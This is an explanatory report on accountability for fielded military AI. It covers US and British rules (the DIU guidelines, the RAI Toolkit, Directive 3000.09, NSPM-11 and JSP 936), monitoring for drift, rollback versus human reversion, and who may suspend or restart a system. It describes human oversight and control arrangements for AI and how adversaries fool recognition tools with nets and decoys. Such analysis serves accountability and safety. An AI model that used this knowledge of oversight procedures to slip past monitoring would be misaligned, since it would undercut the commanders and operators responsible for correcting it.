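# Accountability for military AI in use: monitoring, error debriefs, and the choice between an earlier model and human-run methods

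## What military AI guidelines ask for after a system is fielded

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance video, rank possible targets, plan operations and run air defences. Before a unit receives such a system, engineers test it and an official approves it. Once the system is fielded, meaning that units are using it in operations, someone has to notice when it performs badly, find out why, and decide what the unit will use in the meantime. Accountability depends on assigning these duties to particular people in advance and giving them the authority and data to carry them out.

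Much of the public guidance on the subject comes from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### The main kinds of system

Decision-support systems give people information or recommendations and leave the formal decision to them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) launched one such project, Agent Network, with US Indo-Pacific Command in 2026. According to *Organization*, CDAO's account of its own work, the office plans to deploy the first targeting agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) within a year.

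Recognition tools find and label things in sensor data. The Pentagon's best-known example is Maven, which dates from 2017. It works on imagery and video, and analysts use the results to look at unusual activity in near real time.

Automated air defences track incoming missiles or aircraft and can fire at them faster than a crew could by hand. The American Patriot missile battery has such an automatic mode, though it relies largely on fixed rules and is much older than today's machine learning. Autonomous weapons go further by selecting and attacking targets without human action once a person has activated them. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto radars it detects, is a long-standing example.

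In practice these kinds overlap. A vehicle labelled by a recognition tool may later appear in a decision-support system's list of targets, and the officer reading the list may not know how doubtful the label was. The time available also varies widely. A planner can set aside a questionable recommendation for an hour, but an air defence crew may have only seconds, so the backup for a faulty system has to be ready before the fault appears.

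### Why testing before fielding is not enough

A test shows how a system performed on particular data under particular conditions. For example, engineers might train and test an AI tool that marks military vehicles in drone video using only summer footage of open farmland from one type of camera. Those conditions make up the tool's operating domain, meaning the terrain, sensors, targets and enemy behaviour with which it has performed acceptably.

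Drift is a change in a model's inputs or surroundings that makes its outputs less reliable after fielding. It can happen even if the software stays the same, such as when winter comes, the unit moves into a town, or the drones get a new camera. The tool may still draw boxes around objects with high confidence scores, so the operators see nothing wrong on the screen. To discover the problem, they need ground truth, meaning what was actually there, established independently of the AI.

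Military AI systems can drift as civilian ones do, but enemies also adapt to them. Opposing troops who work out that a tool finds vehicles by their outline will hang nets over them or build decoys. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* reproduces a passage from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, under which an approved weapon can need a new senior review if the countermeasures expected from an enemy, its algorithms or its intended surroundings change substantially.

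A model version is a particular trained model together with the settings, prompts, software and data connections it runs with. The definition includes all of these because a new prompt or data feed can change the outputs even when the trained model stays the same. After any such update, the old test results are for a system the unit no longer has. Fast fielding adds to the difficulty. CDAO advertises that Swarm Forge, a 2026 project with US Special Operations Command, took new drone capabilities from development to fielded use in 90 days. On a schedule that short, some of the learning about a system probably happens after it is fielded.

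People also change as they use a system. Its good record can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, because operators who have seen it succeed many times have less reason to check. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when handing a decision to a machine is inappropriate (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Over months of use, operators may also lose the skill to do the task themselves, which matters a good deal if the military has to withdraw the system.

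When a system starts to fail, a commander has two main ways to replace it. Rollback, which some Pentagon documents call "downversion", means replacing the current model with an earlier version. Human reversion means giving the work and the judgements back to people, with AI removed or reduced to a minor aid. Rollback makes sense if an update introduced the fault. It helps much less if the cause is snow or enemy netting, since the earlier version may never have handled those either. Human reversion avoids the faulty model, but it is usually slower and needs enough people who still know the job.

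A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that requires someone to act, such as an error rate above a stated limit. An error debrief is a structured review held soon after an error or near miss to establish what happened, why, and what must change.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines

The American guidance began with five general principles that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two apply most directly to fielded systems. The department undertook to test its AI for reliability across the whole life cycle, and to keep it governable by retaining the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles do not include specific steps for a programme manager to follow.

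The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, tried to close that gap. It started work in March 2020 and published its "Responsible AI Guidelines" on 15 November 2021. Vergun reported in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that the unit had spent 18 months trying out the guidelines and consulting companies, officials and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The DIU intended the guidelines for its own programmes and had no authority to impose them on the rest of the department.

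The guidelines are worksheets of questions that vendors, military partners and the unit's programme managers answer during planning, development and deployment. They have to consider who might use the technology, whom it might harm, and how to avoid that harm both before the system exists and after deployment, according to a summary for contractors, Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021). The unit named early uses of the guidelines in projects on predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chains, which are not closely related to choosing targets. Critics noted that the guidelines contained nothing on the use of autonomous weapons, and Bryce Goodman, a co-author, conceded that they were not a cure-all, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI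 technologies* (2021).

Eleven vendors tried the worksheets in 2022, and the Defense Innovation Unit published its observations in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. The guidelines are not law, but some companies were confused about this, and their lawyers exchanged many unnecessary messages with the unit before it was clear. A contract can require a company to complete the worksheets to the unit's satisfaction, but no statute defines what counts as success. A company that completes the process has disclosed and documented its problems but may not have solved any of them.

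The review found that in many cases the department had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a vendor's system after deployment, so it depended on vendors to monitor themselves. Customers rarely set money aside for monitoring. Most vendors who had reached the deployment stage were hesitant or slow to share how they managed their models in operation, unless the government specifically required it. As far as the unit knew, nobody in the defence establishment had yet audited a deployed AI system. These observations come from one office, cover a small group of prototypes, and are now four years old. But the unit had reason to present its own initiative well, which makes its admission of these problems more credible.

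### The Responsible AI Toolkit

In June 2022 the department issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan with 64 pieces of work for putting the principles into practice. One product was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released inside the department in September 2023. It opened an interactive version to the public that November, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The toolkit incorporates the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets, civilian standards, and a catalogue of more than 70 software tools and other resources, according to CDAO's slides, *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*.

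Its core is an assessment named SHIELD, after the initials of six activities that Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* sets out in order:

- Set foundations: identify the legal and ethical requirements and the possible harms, and list them as short "statements of concern".
- Hone operationalizations: decide how to measure each requirement and concern.
- Improve and innovate: work on the weaknesses.
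- Evaluate progress: measure the results.
- Log for traceability: check the records and share the lessons.
- Detect via continuous monitoring: watch for worsening performance after fielding.

A team carries its statements of concern through all six stages. Some questions are labeled "gate", and the team should settle these before moving to the next stage. Teams may often have to choose the measures and thresholds for passing themselves.

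The toolkit's introduction gives an example that fits the vehicle-marking tool well, in which a project on detecting and tracking objects must detect unintended consequences to satisfy the "governable" principle. The toolkit recommends competence estimation, which uses software to estimate how fit the system is to decide in a given case, for instance by checking whether an image is unlike anything in the training data. Snow-covered vehicles might trigger such a check even when the tool's own confidence scores stayed high. The check would warn the operators but would not show how many vehicles the tool was missing.

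Under the toolkit, teams that have fielded a system should confirm that the task is still the one they built it for, that incoming data remain valid and secure, and that new data do not make the system worse. They should set up procedures for detecting drift, changes in operational context, misuse, unplanned uses, and loss of operator skill. They should also have a procedure for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that behaves in unintended ways. Before an update, teams should consider whether installing it will take the system out of service at a dangerous moment. They should also set conditions for retiring the system and record near misses in a shared repository so that other projects can learn from them.

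Almost every item on the list requires a procedure but leaves its content open. The list sets no error rate at which a unit must stop using a system, and it gives no method for choosing between an earlier model and human-run methods. This generality is defensible because the same toolkit has to cover both maintenance forecasts and weapons, but it means a programme can complete the list and still have a monitoring plan that nobody could act on.

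The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own, but programme teams can use the completed assessment as evidence in compulsory reviews, including those under the autonomous weapons directive.

On 11 December 2024 the CDAO added a version for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes the same sequence of stages, with new or modified questions and 33 additional tools. The new version begins with a screening guide to help users decide whether generative AI suits the task.

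### Whether the toolkit is still in use

It is unclear whether programmes still work through the toolkit in late 2026. The CDAO's announcement of the generative AI version was still online in July 2026, and budget text in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows that the office planned several pilots and validation exercises for the toolkit in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Plans and a working web page are weak evidence of use, though. The organisation behind the toolkit has also shrunk. By February 2026 the division responsible for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, and its officials doubted they would fill the rest during a restructuring. The council through which the services share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times, citing GAO's findings, reported that 29 of the plan's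 64 pieces of work were incomplete as of April 2026.

The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. According to GAO's summary, responsible AI under this strategy means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and buyers should treat a model's objectivity as a primary criterion. Both points concern what a model will do when asked, rather than whether it still works six months later. The department has kept formal responsibility for the older programme with the CDAO and the services. It agreed to GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

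GAO also surveyed 10 officials, each involved with a different AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so in some cases the decision may not have been made yet. But monitoring needs staff, data links and money, and a programme that postpones the decision may have none of them when its system is fielded.

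So a good deal falls to the people who field and command each system. They have four questions to answer:

- Who watches the system? A companion to the toolkit, Department of Defense's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, has teams name these people and those who may order a rollback.
- When must somebody act, and on what evidence?
- How do people report and review errors, including the near misses that harmed no one?
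- What replaces a failing system, and who does the work until the replacement is ready?

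## Which rules apply now

Few rules on military AI are law. Many are orders inside a defence ministry, which staff must follow because a superior can enforce them, and others are only advice. Outsiders can rarely use the orders in court. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president's order on AI in national security, ends with a standard clause that prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government. To know whether it must monitor a tool or is only advised to, a unit has to check whether the duty comes from a law, an order or advice.

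The law of armed conflict applies whatever software a unit uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. These rules do not mention error rates or model versions. Still, a commander who knows that the vehicle-marking tool has started labelling tractors as armoured vehicles, and goes on using its labels unchecked, would find it hard to argue that the unit had taken every feasible precaution.

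### Directive 3000.09

The main American order on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In a department announcement, an official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change".

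The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, according to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Under the directive, many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantially modified weapon needs a new review covering both stages.

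This rule on modified versions covers systems already in the field, but it depends on someone noticing the change. A programme office knows when it has installed a new algorithm or given a weapon a new set of targets. But a weapon's performance can also drift without any such decision, and the office would find out only if someone was already measuring it.

The directive also excludes much of the AI that armed forces use most. The vehicle-marking tool does not select targets or fire at them, so it needs no senior review, even though an officer may order a strike based on its labels. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy keep a person in the decision. A change in a unit's procedures could therefore make such a weapon autonomous without any change to its software.

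The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that directs weapons. Its *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets will soon be able to select and engage targets without an operator, which is the directive's own test. A definition that covers only the drone or missile would then miss where the decision to strike is made. This seems right, but the wider definition would still exclude a tool that only labels images.

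### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and it replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject and the guidance attached to it. Agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The definition that matters most for fielded systems is that of "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. Under this definition, a unit that cannot find out how often its tool is wrong does not have a controllable system, even if it can easily switch the tool off. The memorandum does not specify how often to monitor, what level of error requires correction, or who must correct it.

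It also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from a loss of performance or data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. This is broad enough to cover both a failed update and enemy decoys, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text, so the definition alone does not require anyone to act. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use the term.

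The memorandum's "accountability" section makes commanders and agency heads at every level responsible for a specific set of obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. This is narrower than CSIS's reading, in which the memorandum places accountability at every level of command. A commander whose tool mistakes a bus for a troop carrier remains answerable under ordinary military rules, to which the memorandum adds little. Its assurance policy also has a clause meant to stop suppliers from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval.

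The White House left most of the detail to later documents:

- an update of Directive 3000.09, due by 3 September 2026, followed by a review every year
- a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due on the same date
- standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, including methods for sustaining high-security systems, due by 3 October.

The last two could supply the monitoring rules the memorandum lacks, although officials have to publish the test methods only where they consider it appropriate.

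The update of Directive 3000.09 was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan. Searches of news and official pages up to early December 2026 found no updated directive. The department may have issued one without publishing it, but the January 2023 version is the one to use until a new text appears.

The speed of the rewrite had already worried some in Congress. A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the department's head, about the risks to American troops and allies. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

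### Principles, strategy and doctrine

The 2020 ethical principles are weaker than the directive. The "governable" principle commits the department to keeping the ability to switch off a system, but it does not oblige anyone to do so when a system starts to fail, and it does not specify what the unit should use afterwards.

In 2021 the department followed the principles with a memo on six tenets, which encourage "real-time monitoring" among other things. According to KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said the department had signalled that people should implement the tenets, but "it's not a department instruction". Four of the 10 officials the GAO surveyed said the requirements for their projects did not align with the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment.

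Hegseth's January 2026 strategy has more force because it is an instruction from the head of the department, but it mainly requires speed. Units are to get new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and a board can waive requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09, the principles and the tenets are not in statute, so the board can apparently waive any of them. Hegseth also told the department in January to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that officials would reassess earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

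The toolkit's advice on rollback and drift matters more when new models arrive every month, but the strategy gives programmes a reason to treat that advice as a barrier. A programme manager who has to choose between following the advice and meeting the secretary's deadline will probably meet the deadline.

In April 2026 the department also revised its doctrine on targeting, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Commanders normally follow joint doctrine but may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders know of it through a report by Bloomberg journalists who read it, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). A new chapter on the future anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current systems a human initiates actions. The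 chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the chapter can both be true, since the reply describes present practice and the chapter is about the future. If forces adopt autonomous targeting systems, monitoring will matter much more, because a person watching a system that acts first has to recognise an error and stop the action in the time left, whereas an analyst today can decline to pass on a doubtful label.

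### What Congress has added

Congress has put a few requirements into law. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year increases congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. The department can still waive Directive 3000.09, but it has to report each waiver to the defence committees and describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1533 of the same act sets up a cross-functional team on assessing AI. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, writes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it expects the team's work to provide "essential institutional guardrails". This is a hopeful reading, because the provision has yet to produce results.

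Two proposals for the 2027 act would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write Directive 3000.09 into law, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. The waiver board could then no longer set the directive's requirements aside. But a law is much harder to revise than a directive, and the White House wants this directive reviewed every year. The House committee's bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive would then apply to some of the decision-support systems that the rules for weapons don't now cover.

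The full House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). New statutes may not settle the matter, because the administration has disputed Congress's authority to limit its power and has refused to follow some of Congress's directions, according to War on the Rocks. Congress would have to respond through budgets, oversight or, at the extreme, impeachment.

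### The United Kingdom

The British rules are more specific about what happens after fielding. They are in Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936, published as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The publication uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The main duties for a system in use are:

- Staff must monitor the operating environment often enough to know that the system is still within its operating domain.
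- They must monitor the AI's performance against the operational requirements. If it supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert should make additional checks of its output.
- If they intend to modify the AI, they must have procedures for assuring that its behaviour stays acceptable. After an update they must test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour.
- If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

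The last duty, in paragraph 91, has no equivalent in the American texts described above. The American principle preserves the ability to switch a system off, whereas a British unit must stop using a system once it is outside its bounds. Staff must also halt the deployment "in a safe manner" when severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent. That qualification matters for air defence, for example, where switching the system off at the wrong moment could kill people.

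JSP 936 also has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. It explicitly covers object detection in surveillance and AI in decision support, so a British unit using the vehicle-marking tool would have all four duties. If the unit began using the tool for another purpose, someone would have to re-examine how people control it and who is accountable. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the department's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

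The wording leaves much to the people running each programme. The ministry does not define "acceptable bounds" or "the appropriate level", and unless someone sets the bounds, nobody can show that the vehicle-marking tool has exceeded them. The required frequency of monitoring also depends on the context, so a team could literally comply with paragraph 180 by checking the tool twice a year, unless its own documents set a stricter requirement.

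Teams may tailor even the "must" requirements where compliance is impossible, provided that they assess and manage the added risk. The rules are weaker for AI that was already running when they arrived, saying only that teams "should" comply as far as possible. The cover note describes the document as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement has to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

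The ministry planned to develop Part 2, which would contain the detailed guidance, during 2024 and shared drafts internally. It also promised to review the publication at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version is due about now. It is unclear whether the ministry has done that review or published Part 2. A British programme should therefore ask the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which manages the policy, for the current text.

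### International commitments

International texts on military AI mostly repeat the idea behind the "governable" principle. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that they should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The declaration is not legally binding, and like the American principle, it covers the ability to stop a system but leaves each state to decide when to use it.

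NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use contain very similar wording. The British ministry describes its principles as closely aligned with them, and in 2024 it was supporting a NATO board developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could eventually matter more than the principles, because an ally would have to produce evidence about any model it shared. In the meantime, a British official who wants to use an ally's AI must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

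The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026. Their documents are also voluntary, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 declaration. The Congressional Research Service notes that states have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act will require organisations that use high-risk civilian systems to monitor them, and to suspend use and inform the provider if they find a serious risk. It places no such duties on a European army that uses a targeting tool, so the army has to rely on national rules.

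### Speed against review

The Pentagon's most developed case for fewer approval steps concerns defences against drones. Hegseth signed a memo on the subject on 28 September 2026, and *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November. The memo is not specific to AI, but its reasoning applies to AI. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). Every approval step needs a responsible owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

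There is a good argument for these rules. An official who approves a bad system can expect an investigation, but one who delays a good system usually faces no consequences, because nobody can say which soldiers it would have saved. Officials will therefore tend to ask for one more test, even when waiting is more dangerous. For example, a base could be under attack by cheap drones while a working defence waits for another office to repeat a safety review. Making officials sign their refusals partly corrects this imbalance.

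Another part of the case is that a test range cannot reproduce an enemy who changes tactics every week, so after a certain point a month of use may teach more than another month of testing. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from each engagement with the autonomous systems it fields in Ukraine. The size of Russia's lead is doubtful, though, because CSIS accepts in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on individual drones and that Russia has only come closest. Hegseth went further than CSIS in a speech at SpaceX in January, saying that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

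An armed force only learns from using AI if it records what happened and compares this with what the AI reported. CSIS asks for systematic post-mission analysis, performance evaluation and risk assessment as forces expand autonomy. Under the counter-drone memo's interim approvals, operators can use a system while others finish the longer-term documentation. This is reasonable if testing has shown that the risk is low or manageable, but operators will encounter some problems that a fuller review might have caught. A 30-day schedule for new models adds to the work, because evidence collected on one version applies less well to the next.

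Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The Pentagon's policy supports him. According to GAO, the department adopted responsible AI partly to get AI into use faster, because it expects troops to take up a system more readily when they have reason to trust it. Faster approval and closer monitoring are therefore compatible in principle, but the department has sped up approvals while leaving its responsible AI office short of staff.

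A force can safely postpone more review when mistakes become visible quickly. If a jammer fails to stop a drone, the crew usually knows within seconds and can report it. Operators cannot see the vehicle-marking tool's misses, so fielding it a month early would teach the unit very little about those misses unless someone had already arranged to check its output against ground truth.

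## Naming who monitors, who can stop the system and who answers for it

Several organisations share the work of running a fielded system like the vehicle-marking tool. Operators watch the screen, a programme office owns the software, a supplier maintains it, and a commander decides what the unit does with the results. If the labels start to go wrong, each can reasonably assume someone else is dealing with it. CDAO's Responsibility Flows Questionnaire, part of the toolkit, sorts the duties into groups.

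### The questionnaire

A team sets procedures for measuring how well the system works, monitoring it after deployment and reporting undesirable behaviour, and names the people who will carry them out. It also assigns roles for audits by the government or outsiders. The team also answers a separate question about how to verify individual outputs. For the vehicle-marking tool, measuring performance and verifying outputs are different jobs, because an engineer can measure the error rate over a month without looking at the label an officer is about to act on.

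The team names who tests how people could misuse the system, by accident or on purpose, and who watches for misuse in practice. It also names who tests for deliberate attacks and who follows new threats. In many units, an intelligence officer would follow new threats. That officer may be the first to hear that enemy crews are hanging nets over their vehicles, but may not know that the unit has a tool that nets can fool.

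Only one question covers changing context: who on the team tracks changes to the deployment context over time? That is too little, given how often drift begins there. Users' declining skills are also covered by one question, in a group about the "stack" that otherwise deals with hardware, infrastructure, data and access permissions. The technician who looks after the servers is unlikely to notice that analysts can no longer find a vehicle without the tool's help, so a unit would do better to have whoever runs its training monitor users' skills.

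The group on errors is the most useful for a unit in the field. Teams set out:

- how they will react when they discover a way in which the system fails, and who will deal with it
- their rollback procedures, and who decides on a rollback, including in unusual cases
- which situations would lead them to "downversion", and who decides that
- who decides when to deactivate the system.

The team describes how it will decide whether to retrain a model, move to a newer version or retire the system, and who is responsible for each decision.

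There is also a question about what would drive a team to "eclipse" the system, but CDAO does not define the word. The nearest clue is in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, where teams list the conditions under which a system will "automatically be sunsetted or eclipsed". Sunsetting normally means planned retirement, so eclipsing may mean replacement by a better system. But the question appears among the responses to errors, where an emergency cut-off would make more sense. The two readings call for different people, because a programme office can plan a replacement over months, whereas an emergency cut-off needs somebody on shift. Teams should write down the action they mean instead of using the word.

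The questionnaire has more serious gaps. Its most searching questions are about whether the person who controls changes during development has the authority to order corrections, full access to the system's inputs and outputs, and procedures that keep the work going if someone else takes over. It has no equivalent questions about the person who controls the system in the field, so a team could give the job of ordering a rollback to someone with no access to the performance data. It also has no question about who may put a system back into use after a deactivation. Commanders and operators appear only in the final question, which is about whether "accountability flows" exist for them, and a team can answer it with a yes.

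These gaps are partly due to timing. The Department of Defense (DoD) says CDAO released the toolkit as a minimum viable product, a basic first version, and planned to add guidance on operations later. A separate DoD self-assessment, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, includes a question on whether there is a clear line of accountability for AI outputs and decisions, but an organisation can answer yes to that too without naming anyone.

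### Who decides what

The toolkit defines five roles for each task: who is responsible for doing it, who is accountable for the result, who supports the work, who gives advice and who is kept informed. In the field, a shorter version is easier to use. The table below is a suggested allocation for the vehicle-marking tool, and no armed force has adopted it. The unit AI officer is a member of the unit whose duties include watching the tool, and the independent tester works outside the programme office.

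| Decision or duty | Who acts | Whom they must tell | Who stands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard a doubtful label | Operator | Shift supervisor, and the unit AI officer by the end of the shift | Another qualified operator |
| Suspend the tool | Any operator on shift | Commander at once, then the unit AI officer and programme office | Shift supervisor or unit AI officer |
| Check labels against ground truth | Unit AI officer | Commander and programme office | Trained deputy AI officer |
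| Watch for new terrain, sensors or enemy methods | Unit AI officer | Commander, programme office and independent tester | Trained deputy AI officer |
| Make sure analysts can still work without the tool | Commander | Unit AI officer and higher headquarters | Deputy commander |
| Choose what the unit uses during a suspension | Commander | Operators, legal adviser and programme office | Deputy commander |
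| Warn of a fault found in the software or at another site | Supplier | Programme office, which tells every unit with the tool | Supplier's duty engineer |
| Provide an earlier version | Programme office | Commander, supplier and independent tester | Programme office's duty engineer |
| Approve a retrained or updated model | Programme office | Commander, operators, legal adviser and independent tester | Official above the programme manager |
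| Report whether tests support a return to use | Independent tester | Commander and programme office | Second tester outside the programme |
| Advise whether a change needs a new legal review | Legal adviser | Commander and programme office | Legal adviser at higher headquarters |
| Return the tool to use | Commander | Operators, programme office and legal adviser | Next commander up the chain |

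Each row gives the decision to one role, and a unit would replace the roles with names and contact details. Stand-ins need the same passwords, data and training as the people they replace, so that they can take over when, for example, the AI officer is asleep.

The supplier's only duty in the table is to warn. Suppliers often know about a fault first because they see problems from several customers, but the June 2026 memorandum has a clause against suppliers disabling a system on their own. The tester has to be independent because a programme manager whose schedule depends on a quick return to service is a poor judge of whether the tool is ready.

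Some tools have no programme office. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes "shadow" adoption, in which units adapt commercial or open-source AI for their own missions without formal acquisition. The commander who permits this takes on the programme office's duties, including keeping an earlier version that works. A unit that can't carry out these duties should not use the tool for targeting.

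### Why stopping should be easier than restarting

In the table, any operator can suspend the tool, but only the commander can return it to use. Reasonable doubt is enough for an operator to suspend it, for example after seeing it label a row of tractors as armoured vehicles. If the operator had to wait for permission, more bad labels could reach the target list. Whoever restarts the tool needs to know what caused the fault, whether the repair worked, and whether it created a new problem. An operator rarely has that information, and the commander usually needs the tester's report to get it.

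Mistakes in stopping and restarting a tool also have different consequences. An operator who stops a working tool slows analysts down for a few hours, but if a commander restarts a faulty one, people who have just heard that it is fixed will probably check it less than before.

JSP 936 already separates the two decisions to some extent, by requiring a review before a withdrawn system returns to use.

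This arrangement doesn't suit every system. An air defence crew that switches off its automatic mode during an attack may let a missile through, so the crew should instead be able to switch to a backup they have practised, such as manual control. An enemy who learns that strange images make operators suspend a tool can produce such images on purpose. A commander should therefore review the pattern of stops, and might limit what a single operator can suspend to one workstation or one mission.

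Operators won't use their power to stop the system if they expect to get in trouble for it. A stop made in good faith should require a short note afterwards and carry no penalty, while restarting the system should require a signature. Soldiers may be relying on the tool, so the concern about delay behind Hegseth's counter-drone memo is valid here too. A deadline for the tester's report would address that concern better than making operators defend each stop.

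### Senior officers, unit officers and draft procedures

Britain has mostly named people at senior level. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Hydrographic Office. These officers ensure that their organisations have suitable processes, training and ways to escalate problems. They are not responsible for technical delivery, assurance of individual systems or operational use. If the Army used the vehicle-marking tool, its senior officer would answer for whether operators had a working way to report bad labels, but someone else would have to switch the tool off.

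The officers' annual statements are too slow to deal with a fault, but they can expose persistent problems. The biggest problem in the first set, mentioned in every statement, was a shortage of qualified people. Some organisations relied on technical experts who supported the senior officer alongside their main jobs, and the ministry accepted that this arrangement would need more structure as the use of AI grew. Several were also setting up groups to keep oversight continuous when a system passes from its developers to the forces that operate it, a point at which a duty can easily be left with no one responsible for it.

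Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the scheme works, because the ministry published only a summary of the statements, with no figures for errors reported or systems suspended. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it bases this on the organisations' own reports. It describes the whole effort as at a "formative stage".

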